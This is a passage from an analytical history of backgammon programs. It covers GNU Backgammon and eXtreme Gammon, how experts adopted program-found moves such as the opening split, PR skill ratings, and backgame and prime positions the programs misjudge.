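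While working on them, Michel found another gap in the data. Among positions with a single trapped checker, about 1,500 had the containing side to roll and only about 30 had the trapped side to roll. This happened because the program saved a position when two searches chose different moves, and a trapped checker rarely has a choice. But a 1-ply search ends with the other player on roll, so it depends on evaluating the kind of position that was scarce in the data. Michel added the race positions again with the other player to roll, which improved 0-ply play a little and 1-ply play a great deal. He then did the same for contact and crashed positions.

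The new networks improved results only slightly. In Michel (2012), *Alternative weights files*, they played five-point matches against the old networks and won 50.19 per cent of a million matches at 0-ply and 50.69 per cent of 100,000 at 2-ply. Both margins are about four standard errors from an even score. Errors on trapped checkers and crashed boards lost the program few matches against an opponent not built to exploit them.

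Michel then rolled out the rest of the training set. In *Confused*, Michel (2015) considers this the main reason the newer networks were better. He had started them from small random weights and left the inputs and the number of hidden units of the main networks unchanged, so the gain had to come from the training. The training probably also ran longer than Heled's, taking a few weeks on a much faster computer. In another message, Michel explains that he also had the benchmark positions rolled out again, because the old values came from different networks and some were badly wrong about the chance of a backgammon. Play at odd search depths also caught up with play at even depths. With the older networks, Michel notes, the program had been slightly stronger at 2-ply than at 3-ply.

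### What is known about eXtreme Gammon

Players can test eXtreme Gammon's moves, but they cannot inspect its networks or training data as they can with GNU Backgammon. If it plays backgames better than an earlier program, they cannot tell whether the improvement came from new inputs, better training positions or a larger network. They also cannot check which kinds of position were missing from its training.

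The publisher's *Analyzed Games* presents five sessions of 200 games played by eXtreme Gammon version 1, with rollouts of most of the moves. In the first session, version 2 would have chosen differently about once per game, making the better choice 137 times and the worse one 80 times. Its PR was 0.45 lower, worth about 0.027 points in a game with 30 decisions. If eXtreme Gammon's own rollouts determined which choice was better, errors common to both versions would not show up.

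eXtreme Gammon has three levels between an ordinary search and a full rollout, XG Roller, XG Roller+ and XG Roller++, which run short truncated rollouts. Michel compared XG Roller++ with his own truncated rollouts of 324 games, which stopped after eight turns and finished with a 2-ply evaluation.

Michel also reported Dufaure's claim on a backgammon forum that XG Roller++ was generally about as good as a full rollout. Michel did not find this quite true of similar rollouts in GNU Backgammon, because that program's estimates at the stopping point were not accurate enough. Dufaure could still be right about eXtreme Gammon if its evaluator is better, but his claim is weakest in positions the evaluator systematically misjudges.

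One level can also run inside another. In the rollouts that Timothy Chow published on his page *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, a 2-ply search (which eXtreme Gammon labels 3-ply) chose the checker moves and XG Roller made the cube decisions, so each cube decision in the simulated games involved a small rollout. Rollouts of 5,184 games per move took from a quarter of an hour to about four hours.

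### The comparisons of 2007 and 2010

Developers and players had trouble establishing which program was strongest. In one early test, GNU Backgammon 0.13 won 56 of 100 seven-point matches against Snowie 4. Two equally strong programs would produce a margin at least that large in about a quarter of such tests, and when the testers adjusted the results for luck, the two programs came out equal.

Chow's page summarises two later comparisons. In 2007 Torsten Schoop ran a head-to-head competition between the neural-network programs JellyFish, BGBlitz, Snowie and GNU Backgammon. GNU Backgammon did best, and JellyFish was decidedly weaker than the other three. In 2010 Michael Depreli organised a comparison of BGBlitz, Snowie, GNU Backgammon and the first version of eXtreme Gammon, and eXtreme Gammon came out strongest. Both took place before Michel's retraining, so they don't show how his networks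 compared with eXtreme Gammon.

### Corrections to *Backgammon Boot Camp*

Players could use a stronger program to recheck what they had learned from a weaker one. Walter Trice began work on the Fortuitous Press textbook *Backgammon Boot Camp* in 2001 and used Snowie 3 to test its positions. The book's error list gives all 26 cases in which eXtreme Gammon 2 contradicted the original answer. Judging by the numbering of the listed positions, the book has at least 119, including at least 51 in the chapter on backgames, so most of Trice's answers stood.

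Fifteen of the 26 errors concerned backgames. These averaged 0.053 points, compared with 0.030 for the others, and accounted for 70 per cent of the total equity lost. The publisher added corrections to the text itself only for errors of about 0.04 points or more, and seven of those ten corrections concerned backgames.

Eight of the backgame errors were cube decisions, and in every one of them the player with the backgame was stronger than Snowie had indicated:

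- In four positions, the book recommended doubling against a backgame when it was slightly better to wait. These errors cost between 0.014 and 0.038.
- In three, it advised the backgame player to pass a double that he should have taken. In one of these the other side should not even have doubled, an error of 0.095.
- In the last, the backgame player had already hit his shot and was now doubling. The book advised his opponent to take, but passing was better by 0.169, the largest error in the list. Trice himself had called Snowie's result "very surprising".

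If Snowie's errors had been equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all eight underrating the backgame player would be one in 256. A systematic error explains the pattern better. Backgames require difficult timing decisions, and Snowie probably lost more equity playing them than playing against them. The corrections rely on eXtreme Gammon 2, which played this phase much better than its predecessors but still misevaluated some backgames.

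### Wiggins's JellyFish rollouts

Chow rechecked another book, Norm Wiggins's *Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, which relied on JellyFish rollouts. He entered every position into eXtreme Gammon 1.21 and analyzed it with XG Roller+. Where this suggested a problem, his friend Miller Maley ran a full rollout with version 2.00. Chow lists ten notable disagreements, the most dramatic in positions 3, 14 and 89. In position 14, eXtreme Gammon's best move was better than any other by 0.039, and Wiggins had not mentioned that move.

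Position 3 is the earlier example of a hit on the 5-point with a 3 still to play. JellyFish preferred to carry the hitting checker on to the 2-point, the move that eXtreme Gammon rated 0.124 worse. The rollout results show why the choice is difficult:

| Move | Wins | Gammons won | Gammons lost | Cubeless equity | Cubeful equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a checker from the 13-point | 42.6% | 27.5% | 30.1% | −0.202 | −0.070 |
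| Carry on to the 2-point | 42.5% | 21.9% | 20.5% | −0.139 | −0.194 |

JellyFish's move is better by 0.063 in the cubeless figures, which are calculated from the rollout's percentages, count every gammon in full and ignore the cube. eXtreme Gammon's move is better overall only because of the cube and the Jacoby rule. If the opponent hits back after that move, the rule forces her to double before she can win a gammon, which gives the player the cube. Without the Jacoby rule, she can play for a gammon without doubling, and the move's advantage shrinks from 0.124 to 0.083. A program could therefore estimate the chances of winning and losing gammons quite accurately in this position and still recommend the wrong move.

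Chow also found many positions in which the programs agreed on the best move but differed substantially on its equity. He usually left these out, so his list understates how often JellyFish misjudged a position.

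## How expert players took up the programs' moves, from 1992

Neurogammon had learned by copying Tesauro's own moves. A few years later, experts began to copy moves they had first seen in TD-Gammon's games and rollouts. The best-known case concerns the first move of the game.

### Slotting and splitting

With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players usually play the larger number by bringing a checker down from the 13-point. They can use the 1 to slot, moving a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point and hoping to cover it next turn. Fifteen of the opponent's 36 rolls hit it there (any 4, 3-1, 2-2 and 1-1), and a player who is hit loses 20 pips. Or they can split, moving one of their two back checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point, where they lose only two pips if hit.

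According to Tesauro, nearly all experts had slotted for thirty years before Robertie's 1992 article presented TD-Gammon rollouts that favoured splitting. A few top players tried the split and won some notable tournaments with it, and others followed. In March 1995 Tesauro wrote that the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

Tesauro's claim was too sweeping for the 2-1. In the same month, a reader of an internet backgammon newsgroup asked about it. Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, replied that rollouts by Expert Backgammon, TD-Gammon and JellyFish had changed how experts opened. The split had come out clearly better than the slot with a 4-1 and a bit better with a 5-1. But with a 2-1, the two were still the most common plays and seemed about equal.

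Much longer rollouts by a stronger program later gave nearly the same answers. These are the money-play equities in eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)*, with 95 per cent intervals:

| Roll | Slot | Split | Better play | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0120 ± 0.0021 | +0.0038 ± 0.0020 | Slot | 0.008 |
| 4-1 | −0.0121 ± 0.0113 | −0.0052 ± 0.0112 | Split | 0.007 |
| 5-1 | −0.0093 ± 0.0077 | +0.0102 ± 0.0069 | Split | 0.020 |

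The margins for 2-1 and 5-1 are too large to be luck. The 4-1 rollout used only 2,592 games for each play, and eXtreme Gammon gives the split an 80 per cent chance of being best. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 1 away* includes a 4-1 rollout of 46,656 games for a match in which the player needs one point and his opponent needs three. The split is also better there, by 0.012.

The tournament successes that won players over could not have shown whether splitting or slotting was better. Each of the three rolls starts one game in fifteen, and a player moves first in half his games. The switch to splitting visibly changed expert practice, but on the figures in the table, a player who always splits gains only about 0.0006 points per game over one who always slots. Detecting an edge of 0.05 points takes about 10,000 games, so detecting this one would take tens of millions, and only a rollout could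 compare the two plays.

### The other opening rolls

Woolsey's 1995 list covers all fifteen opening rolls and has held up well. For every roll, eXtreme Gammon's best play is either his first choice or one he called about equal. Players had once laughed at making the 2-point with a 6-4, but Woolsey rated it level with the usual plays, and in the opening book it is only 0.0002 behind the best. With a 5-3, many players used to bring two checkers down from the 13-point. Woolsey called this vastly inferior to making the 3-point, and the difference in the book is 0.079.

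Programs much weaker than eXtreme Gammon therefore found almost the same opening moves. But the opening was a favourable test for them. TD-Gammon had begun every training game from the starting position, so it had trained on it far more than on most other positions.

### The return of the 2-1 slot

Woolsey warned readers of his list that programs weak in backgames might undervalue slotting and that the rollouts ignored the doubling cube.

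Both warnings mattered for the 2-1. In 2002 Snowie 4, which reputedly played backgames better, favoured the slot at almost every match score, except when the player particularly needed to avoid losing a gammon. *Snowie 4* reports that no rollouts by earlier programs had favoured the slot, although Montgomery's long JellyFish rollout had already given it slightly more wins. Snowie 4 also slotted so often in other positions that one player called it the "Mad Slotter" and expected it to bring back the style of the 1980s.

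In eXtreme Gammon's rollouts, the slot wins 50.44 per cent of games and the split 49.99, but the slot also loses more gammons, 14.54 per cent against 13.72. Without the cube, the slot's equity is +0.0065 and the split's is +0.0043. That difference of about 0.002 is too small to separate from luck in 46,656 games, but it grows to 0.008 with the cube. The early rollouts could therefore have been right that the plays were about equal without a cube and still have left out most of the reason to slot.

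The slot's lead also depends on the match score. When the player needs one point and his opponent three, only the opponent's gammons count, and the lead shrinks to 0.002. When both need two points, the lead is 0.041 in eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 2 away*, although equities at that score are on a different scale from those in money play.

The program's users produced these rollouts by running the critical openings at high settings and pooling the results. eXtreme Gammon (2011) lists the last update as November 2013. The book's assessment is therefore older than the programs of 2026, but the margins are so small that a new assessment of the 2-1 would hardly affect anyone's results.

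### Sylvester's 4-4

TD-Gammon's choices also differed from experts' in the middle of the game, where the stakes were higher. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had a 4-4 to play. He used two 4s to hit a blot and make his 4-point, and the other two to move a pair of checkers from his 11-point to his 7-point, a better place for a block. Kent Goulding, Robertie and Nack Ballard, the three world-class commentators at the match, all approved.

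When Tesauro later gave the position to TD-Gammon, it made the same 4-point but used the other 4s to move the two back checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. Traditional thinking rejected this play because it gave up the 21-point, an anchor in the opponent's home board, for a point outside it, and because it left the blocking checkers where they were. TD-Gammon's rollout put the play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, about a hundred times what the change of opening play gains per game. Tesauro reported that most experts accepted the result, and that results like it were changing how they judged complex positions, including the value of the 17-point as an anchor, which they had underrated.

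This evidence is weaker than that on the openings because TD-Gammon both suggested the move and ran the rollout. As Woolsey later pointed out, a rollout tends to favour the choice of the program that runs it. That bias would have to be large to produce a difference of a tenth of a point, but a rollout by a different program would have been a better test.

### From experts' books to programs

Pack writes in *Limiting Gammonish Volatility* that before the programs, the only reliable way to become a top player was to watch or play against world-class players. Woolsey and Robertie published books that analyzed the key decisions of championship finals. Students now tend to study one theme at a time, such as bearing off or priming, using a program for the answers. Pack regrets that they have lost interest in the great matches.

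Storer (2001), reviewing Jeremy Bagai's *Classic Backgammon Revisited*, describes how quickly players adopted the programs' ideas. In the 1990s players came across these ideas on internet servers and found that the ideas worked. In 1996 Hal Heinrich and Woolsey published *New Ideas in Backgammon*, which used JellyFish to re-examine positions that very strong players had mostly got wrong. Bagai then used Snowie 3 to correct the published answers to 120 problems from five of the most respected books of the 1970s and 1980s.

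More than 40 of the 120 came from Barclay Cooke's *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (1978). Bagai found that over half of that book's solutions were wrong, some absurdly so by the standards of 2001. Players had copied errors from experts long before they could copy them from programs. Storer found, for example, that a French textbook of 1989 repeated Cooke's mistaken analysis of one problem almost exactly.

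Older expert advice was sometimes right. Keith (2013), in *Rollout of Game 1, Position 2a*, used eXtreme Gammon to check a game from an earlier book by Cooke and Jon Bradshaw. The rollout supported their view that a player was right to slot his 5-point with a 5-1 early in the game. Two positions later, they praise a 4-2 play as an example of expert tactics that average players seldom follow. Two other plays did better in the rollout, so the one they praised gave up at least 0.028 points.

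These examples show that leading players held mistaken beliefs, but not how often they erred in play. Bagai chose his problems because the answers were wrong, and authors pick difficult positions for their books. A fair comparison would need one program's error rates for complete matches from each decade. Berliner said that Villa made the correct play almost every time in 1979, but he was judging by the beliefs of the time. In 1997 Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose 5 to 6 mEq per move, which would be a PR of 2.5 to 3, close to the very best players of today. But this was a guess about a different set of positions, judged by TD-Gammon, and it left out cube decisions. Experts have very probably improved since the 1970s, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

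### How eXtreme Gammon became the measure of skill

Players also began to use the programs to grade themselves. *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (freerangestats.info, 2016) describes how a player saves his games from an online server and runs them through eXtreme Gammon, GNU Backgammon or Snowie to see where he went wrong and whether his opponent was as lucky as he seemed.

At first, people had to know which program had produced an error rate to make much sense of it. GNU Backgammon divides a player's total error by the number of non-trivial decisions that player made, while Snowie 4 divided it by the number of moves both players made. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* reports that its error rate averaged 1.4 times Snowie 4's in about 300 matches. eXtreme Gammon's PR has since become the common scale, and players' titles depend on it.

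The thresholds are easier to picture as points per game. With 30 decisions in a game:

| PR | Meaning | Equity lost per decision | Equity lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Grand Master | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | Super Grand Master | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 2.0 | Roughly where players start to call a performance superhuman | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | PureTD without look-ahead | 0.0016 | 0.05 |

By this reckoning, a player at the Grand Master threshold would lose about 0.19 points per game to PureTD. Robertie had judged TD-Gammon 1.0 to be about that far behind the best humans in 1991. "Superhuman" here means better than human players, but a program with a PR just below 2 may still give away a tenth of a point every game.

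PR suits titles because it depends much less on the dice than match results do. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference* analyses 3.3 million matches of between one and 13 points. A player whose PR was ten points better than his opponent's won only 59.7 to 73.4 per cent of matches, depending on their length, even though ten points is more than twice the gap between a Grand Master and perfect play.

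### Lessons that players had to unlearn

A player who studies with a program remembers its moves, but he also remembers the reasons he found for them. *Snowie 4* pities the strong players who had spent long hours explaining the results of earlier programs and would now have to start again. One of its examples comes from a doubles final that an expert had annotated with Snowie 3 rollouts. On the second move, a side had a 2-1 to play and used the 1 to make the 5-point. The question was the 2:

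| Play for the 2 | Snowie 3 rollout | Snowie 4 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| From the 13-point to the 11-point | +0.134 | +0.145 |
| From the 11-point to the 9-point | +0.133 | +0.123 |
| From the 24-point to the 22-point | +0.100 | +0.175 |

The annotator had taken Snowie 3's result as a sign of how strong a spare checker on the 9-point is. Snowie 4's rollout ranked the play with that spare last, and the play Snowie 3 had ranked last came out best by 0.03. Players who had drawn the annotator's lesson from this position had therefore learned a mistake made by Snowie 3.

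In the same match, people who had rejected Snowie 3's verdicts did better. When one rollout ranked a play first, Woolsey wrote that he was "not inclined to believe it". Snowie 4 rated the play he preferred 0.02 higher. Snowie 4 could be wrong too. In a game between Frank Talbot and Nishikawa Kiyokazu, a search at its strongest setting rated Talbot's move a blunder of 0.125. A player could see the error by counting rolls. Talbot needed to bring his rear checkers up to his 20-point before his position collapsed, and the search's top-rated move cut the number of rolls that did so from 13 to 11. Snowie 4's own rollout then put Talbot's move only 0.005 behind the best and the search's top-rated move 0.084 behind.

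Even when the move is right, a player can learn the wrong reason for it. In one of Magriel's problems, Black has to break either his 7-point or his 8-point to play a double 1. Magriel chose to break the 7-point, which aimed more checkers at a White straggler. Rollouts by Snowie 3 and JellyFish both rated breaking the 8-point higher. Bagai explained that the 7-point, unlike the 8-point, would form part of a prime. Storer suspected that the result depended more on which numbers each side could use on the next roll. To test this, he moved one of White's points by one space, which changed the useful numbers without changing Black's prime. JellyFish now rated Magriel's play better by 0.019, and by 0.074 when Storer moved the point the other way. The prime therefore could not be the whole explanation, and a player who relied on it would have chosen the wrong play in both altered positions.

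### Grading people by a program that may be wrong

PR measures disagreements with eXtreme Gammon, which are not always errors. Suppose a player makes a move that is truly 0.03 better than the program's choice but that the program rates 0.02 worse. The 0.02 counts against him in his PR. Another player who has memorised the program's choice loses 0.03 by playing it, but none of that loss counts in his PR. If PRs have fallen since players began training with eXtreme Gammon, part of the fall may reflect closer agreement with the program rather than better play.

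How much this matters depends on the position. Madsen (2024), in *Mistake, errors and statistics*, had GNU Backgammon analyse 343 of his online matches at several search depths. The totals at 2-, 3- and 4-ply were mostly similar, so search depth made little difference to a player's overall grade, but it could substantially change the error assigned to a single move. One of his moves was an error of 0.016 at 3-ply and 0.116 at 4-ply. Another fell from 0.147 to 0.070, and the program's top-ranked move also changed. Madsen had picked out the positions where the results at the two depths differed most, and many of them were backgames.

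Some evidence from outside eXtreme Gammon also suggests that PR measures real skill. On OpenGammon, players with better PRs won more matches, and match results do not depend on any program's evaluation of a move. Strehl trained PureTD without using eXtreme Gammon, yet its PR of 0.80 means that the two programs agree far more closely than the best humans agree with eXtreme Gammon, by either title standard. This evidence supports PR as an average over ordinary games. It is less useful for comparing two Super Grand Masters, whose PRs might differ by a few tenths, or for judging positions that both programs misjudge.

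A decision that wins money can also worsen a player's PR. In 39 of Madsen's positions he doubled when he should have played on for a gammon. These doubles gave up an average of 0.13, because a correct opponent would have passed. Eight opponents took instead and lost an average of 0.75, which comes to 0.15 per double over all 39, slightly more than Madsen had given up. In another 95 positions he doubled too early, gave up an average of 0.14, and got back only 0.03 from opponents who wrongly passed. The 39 doubles are too few to establish a profit, but a player who exploited his opponents in this way would earn more and have a worse PR.

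## Positions the programs misjudge, and whether an opponent can profit

The programs make their worst errors in a few unusual kinds of position: backgames and superbackgames, primes that have to move a long way, and some endings after a late hit. Whether an opponent can profit from these errors depends largely on how much equity they give up to reach such a position.

### Backgames and timing

In a backgame, the defender wants to hold his anchors until he hits a late shot, but he has to move something every turn while he waits. If his other checkers run out of useful moves, he must break up his home board, and then he cannot contain a checker even if he hits one. Players call this problem timing. Timing reverses some of the usual values. Being hit can help the defender because a checker sent back gives him more moves to play, and hitting too early can hurt him.

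Woolsey annotated a long match game against Scott Cole in which both players acted on this. Woolsey once moved a checker from his 6-point to his 2-point and left it exposed, because he would welcome a hit and did not want to keep Cole stuck on the bar. Cole repeatedly chose not to cover a blot so that Woolsey would be forced to hit it. The checker sent back would give Cole other moves, so he could hold his prime for longer.

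Woolsey wrote that programs often do not understand timing or the proper goals in difficult backgames, and he expected Snowie to dislike several of his plays. But he did not claim those plays were correct, and he thought he should probably have passed the double he accepted early in the game. When a strong player and a program disagree about a backgame, either may be wrong.

*The neural net backgammon programs* reports Woolsey's view that, of the early programs, TD-Gammon was stronger than JellyFish in backgames and priming battles, while JellyFish was better at attacking. Each program also tended to choose the kind of game it played best. The paper suggests that a program wins more often in self-play from positions it plays well, so it learns to rate them higher. This would give it some protection, because it would avoid its weak positions when it had a choice, but an opponent's choices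 could still lead it into them.

### Moving a prime around the board

In a superbackgame, the defender may build a six-point prime in front of an opposing checker while most of his own checkers are still far from home. He then has to bring the whole prime home without letting the trapped checker escape. He usually does this by moving checkers from the back of the prime to make the next point in front.

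Moving a prime home can take twenty turns or more, and a 2-ply search covers only two of them, so the evaluator still has to score a position with the prime far from home. If that score doesn't reflect the value of keeping the prime together, a slightly deeper search won't correct the error. A full rollout reaches the end of the game, but the program may break the prime in most of the simulated games.

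In *Positions that the bots screw up*, an online discussion he started, Chow (2012) wrote that he had gathered from the programmers that they could train a network to roll a prime home, but that this tended to make it worse in normal positions. He thought dynamic programming, which works out exact values backwards from the end of the game, could solve the problem better than any network, but that the result would be useful only in positions that almost never occur.

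Michel's retraining of GNU Backgammon suggests that the trade-off may be avoidable. He added several hundred positions with trapped checkers, and the new networks won slightly more matches than the old ones. But he also changed other training data, and he was correcting a milder form of the problem than a prime that has to cross the whole board.

### Estimates that change with search depth

Comparing a program's equity estimates for a position at different search depths can expose an error even when nobody knows the correct equity. A search only averages over the coming rolls, so a perfect evaluator would give the same equity at every depth. If the estimates at two depths differ by D, at least one of them is wrong by D/2 or more.

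Eberlein (2004), in *gnubg backgame failings*, gave a striking example from a development version of GNU Backgammon. The program was bearing off against a backgame and had a 5-4 to play, with two legal moves:

| Move | 0-ply | 1-ply | 2-ply | 3-ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear off from the 5-point, move from the 6-point to the 2-point | 1.114 | 0.303 | 1.007 | 0.269 |
| Bear off from the 5-point and the 4-point | 1.027 | 0.278 | 0.939 | 0.219 |

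The 0-ply and 3-ply estimates for the first move differ by 0.845, so at least one is wrong by more than 0.42. Yet the first move has the highest estimate at every depth, by 0.025 to 0.087. If it is the better move, an opponent would gain nothing from the bad estimates on this turn, though such errors could still lead the program to a wrong cube decision.

The estimates are close to 1 at even depths and close to 0.3 at odd depths. Even-depth searches stop with the opponent about to roll, while odd-depth searches stop with the player about to roll. The network's estimates therefore depended far too much on whose turn it was. In positions with a trapped checker, Michel later traced this problem to training data that mostly had the same side on roll. Eberlein tried a rollout to settle the matter but gave up when a bug made the side bearing off lose gammons after it had taken checkers off.

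Chow gave a similar example for eXtreme Gammon 2, from a game between two of his friends. One player had borne off eight checkers and had one straggler left, while the other held a five-point prime still far from home. The friend who ran the analysis moved one checker slightly and evaluated the new position. A 2-ply search gave the leader a 91.76 per cent chance of winning, with every win a gammon. A 3-ply search gave him 53.04 per cent, with gammons in only 20.62 per cent of games. Counting gammons and backgammons, the leader's cubeless equity fell from about 2.49 to 0.41.

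Chow's friend concluded that no rollout of the position would mean anything. Chow agreed but admitted he could not refute someone who believed a rollout despite the swings in the estimates. Steady estimates don't show that a program is right either, because it may make the same mistake at every depth.

### Robertie's position, worked by hand

To avoid this argument, Chow wanted a position simple enough for a person to calculate the answer. He chose one from Robertie's book *Advanced Backgammon* that illustrates the Kauder paradox. The paradox involves the beaver, an optional rule in money play that lets a player who accepts a double immediately double again and keep the cube. A player normally beavers only if the first double was a mistake. In a Kauder paradox, the double and the beaver are both correct.

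Black is on roll, with fourteen checkers on his first three points and one on his 10-point. White has three checkers on each of Black's 5-point through 9-point. Black's last checker can only get past with a 6, which comes up in 11 of the 36 rolls. After that, Black needs about eight turns to bear off. White needs 180 pips, or about 22 turns, just to bring all his checkers home, so Black wins a gammon.

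If Black misses, assume that White can double and Black has to pass. Players call this a cash. The stake starts at 1 and the Jacoby rule applies:

| Cube action | Black rolls a 6 | Black misses | Black's equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No double | +1 | −1 | (11 − 25)/36 = −0.389 |
| Double, take | +4 | −2 | (44 − 50)/36 = −0.167 |
| Double, beaver | +8 | −4 | (88 − 100)/36 = −0.333 |

White should beaver, because Black then loses 0.333 instead of 0.167. Black should still double, because he would lose 0.389 otherwise. Doubling makes his gammons count, which gains him more than he loses by playing for a higher stake as the underdog.

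The paradox requires Black's probability p of rolling his winning number to be between 0.30 and 0.333. Doubling is right when 12p − 4 is greater than 2p − 1, or p > 0.30, and a beaver is right when 6p − 2 is below zero, or p < 0.333. Here p is 0.306, so both are right.

A participant called Walt rolled the position out with eXtreme Gammon 2, using 1,296 games and a 2-ply search for the moves. The result for a double and a take was +1.238 for Black, with an interval of ±0.119, so the program recommended that White pass. By the hand calculation, White would lose 1 point by passing and gain 0.333 by beavering, so passing is an error of 1.333 points.

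Chow first set up the example from memory and got it wrong, placing fourteen Black checkers on the 1-point and the last on the 7-point. Paul Epstein, another participant, pointed out that a 6 would then nearly always win a backgammon. If White took, Black would average 11/36 × 6 − 25/36 × 2 = +0.444 points, so White should take but not beaver. eXtreme Gammon's rollout gave +3.542, still about three points above the hand calculation, and the program again recommended a pass. Grunty, a participant who had the book, then supplied the correct position, which Robertie had called very implausible.

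### How sure is the hand calculation?

The weak link is the assumption that White can cash after Black misses. Let v be Black's average loss after a miss, per unit of the stake. The equity of a double and a take is then

(44 − 50v)/36

A cash means v = 1, which gives an equity of −0.167. If the position after a miss were even, v would be 0 and the equity would be +1.222, almost exactly eXtreme Gammon's figure. Walt's short rollout of the position after a miss put it close to even, with White's equity at −0.081 if he kept the cube and an interval of ±0.167. The whole disagreement therefore depends on how often White can bring his prime home.

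Walt tested this by playing about 40 games against eXtreme Gammon from the position after a miss, roughly half of them from each side. He won about two games in three with either side. Against an equally good opponent, his winning rates from the two sides should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to about 133. With 20 games on each side, the standard error of that total is about 15 percentage points, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. Walt also saw the program avoid forming a prime on the far side of the board, and later break one for no good reason he could see.

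His games also cast doubt on Robertie's answer. Rolling the prime home was harder than Walt had expected. Double 4s, double 5s and 6-5 were often awkward, and he sometimes had to give Black a chance to escape. Playing White, he lost about a third of the games, and half of those losses were gammons. Ignoring the cube and any gammons that White won, this makes v about 2/3 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.17 and the equity of a double and a take about +0.99. Taking would then be a very close decision for White, and a beaver would be a serious mistake.

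Walt played quickly, over his second and third glasses of wine, and was nearly certain that he had misplayed some of the positions. Epstein thought there was a 75 per cent chance that Walt's mistakes were the main reason for White's losses, and a 20 per cent chance that Robertie was wrong. Chow cited another expert, Casper van der Tak, who thought Black should pass after a miss. The games are fairly good evidence that eXtreme Gammon played the prime badly, but it is still unclear how far its rollout was from the true equity.

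### Do such positions come up in real games?

Neil Robins, another participant, was unimpressed by positions set up by hand. He asked for a superbackgame from an actual match in which an eXtreme Gammon 2 rollout favoured a clearly wrong move, and said he did not believe he had ever seen one. He thought it was about thirty years since all fifteen of his own checkers had been sent back.

Chow replied that his claim was only about a "prop", in which players agree on a position and play it repeatedly. He thought a person could easily set one up and beat eXtreme Gammon heavily, but he was not sure that anyone could steer the program into such a position from the start of a game. He cited Daniel Murphy's account of beating GNU Backgammon at 2-ply with a superbackgame strategy, but gave no scores.

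In May 2015 Chow played a seven-point match against eXtreme Gammon, and in one game the program made what he considered a series of obvious blunders. After rolling double 2s, it moved one checker from its 10-point to its 8-point and three from its 6-point to its 4-point. Chow wrote in 2019 that no halfway decent human player would have ranked this among the best fifty plays. He expected GNU Backgammon to behave similarly in such positions.

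A GNU Backgammon user then analysed the position with a 4-ply search. The move that he took to be correct, which hit two blots, appeared only 49th in the program's list. The default move filter had kept 16 moves after the 0-ply evaluation, and this was not one of them. When he raised the limit to 50, the move came out first:

| Move | Default filter | Wider filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hit two blots | +0.115 (0-ply only) | +0.164 |
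| Hit one blot and move a back checker | +0.138 | +0.138 |

Chow concluded that players need to change the default settings to get the programs' full strength, and that deeper search makes up for occasional errors in evaluation. His test shows that a filter can hide a good move. But the error it exposed was in GNU Backgammon and was only 0.026 points by that program's own estimate. He could only suspect that something similar had happened in eXtreme Gammon. The equities also came from the kind of evaluator whose accuracy he was questioning. And a wider filter would not have helped Walt's opponent to value a prime.

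Some evidence suggests that specialised training can fix these weaknesses. Robert Wachtel wrote a book about endings in which a player has held only the opponent's 1-point and hopes to win with a late hit. Keith notes in *In the Game Until the End*, a page about the book, that Wachtel updated it in 2014 with eXtreme Gammon rollouts, which had not been available in the early 1990s. Chow gathered from the revised edition that Dufaure had significantly improved eXtreme Gammon's play after the coup classique, a manoeuvre in these endings, but he called this evidence anecdotal. If it is right, the next version of a program may fix a published weakness.

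### The cost of steering

Suppose an opponent has found a kind of backgame in which a program's extra errors are worth 0.50 points to him. To get there he must make moves that give up 0.30 points in total, and the dice do not always cooperate. His average gain is

(chance of reaching the position × 0.50) − 0.30

In an invented example, an opponent who reaches the misjudged position in 40 per cent of games loses 0.10 points per game, breaks even at 60 per cent, and gains 0.05 at 70 per cent. A large weakness can therefore be worth little or nothing to an opponent.

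The opponent can lose less by abandoning the plan when the rolls make it unlikely to work. Suppose he concedes 0.15 at first, and the other 0.15 only in the 60 per cent of games that still look promising. If he still reaches the position in 40 per cent of all games, his average is 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.09 = −0.04, instead of −0.10.

He must also play the backgame well. If he loses 0.20 points there on his own difficult decisions, his net gain from the position falls from 0.50 to 0.30. He would then be left with a loss of 0.09 even if he reached it in 70 per cent of games. Even Woolsey was unsure of many of his moves against Cole. Experts generally avoid backgames because a competent opponent can usually spoil the timing.

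The doubling cube can help or hurt the opponent. As he falls behind, the program will double. If passing is correct, he either passes and the game ends before he reaches the position he wants, or takes and adds another error to his losses. If taking is correct, every later error counts double. Suppose he gives up his 0.30 points at a stake of 1, and the program makes its errors at a stake of 2. Those errors are then worth 1.00 point instead of 0.50, so reaching the position in 40 per cent of games would give him an average profit of 0.10 points.

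The program may also misjudge whether to double. All eight of the backgame cube errors corrected in *Backgammon Boot Camp* underrated the player with the backgame. A program with that bias might double too early against a backgame, so its opponent would lose less by steering the game into one.

### How many games an edge would take to show

Suppose someone has found a strategy that wins 0.1 points per game from a program. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points per game, the same estimate used for TD-Gammon's matches, his results would look like this:

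| Games | Standard error (points per game) | Chance that he is ahead | Chance that his lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 66% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.14 | 76% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 90% | 24% |
| 2,400 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 50% |
| 4,900 | 0.04 | over 99% | 80% |

After 300 games, the opponent would have about a one in four chance of being behind, and might abandon a strategy that worked. Someone with no edge would be ahead about half the time. At ten minutes a game, 4,900 games would take more than 800 hours.

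Subtracting the luck could cut the 4,900 games to somewhere between 200 and 1,600, depending on how well the program evaluates the positions.

A better plan is to test the steps separately, starting from the target position as Walt did. If the program's errors there are worth 0.50 points, about 200 ordinary games would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting them. The opponent could use rollouts, which are more reliable in ordinary positions, to estimate how many points his early concessions lose, and count how often he reached the target. Nobody in Chow's discussion combined all three measurements, so none of its examples establishes that an opponent can profit from the start of a game.

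### Long sessions against people

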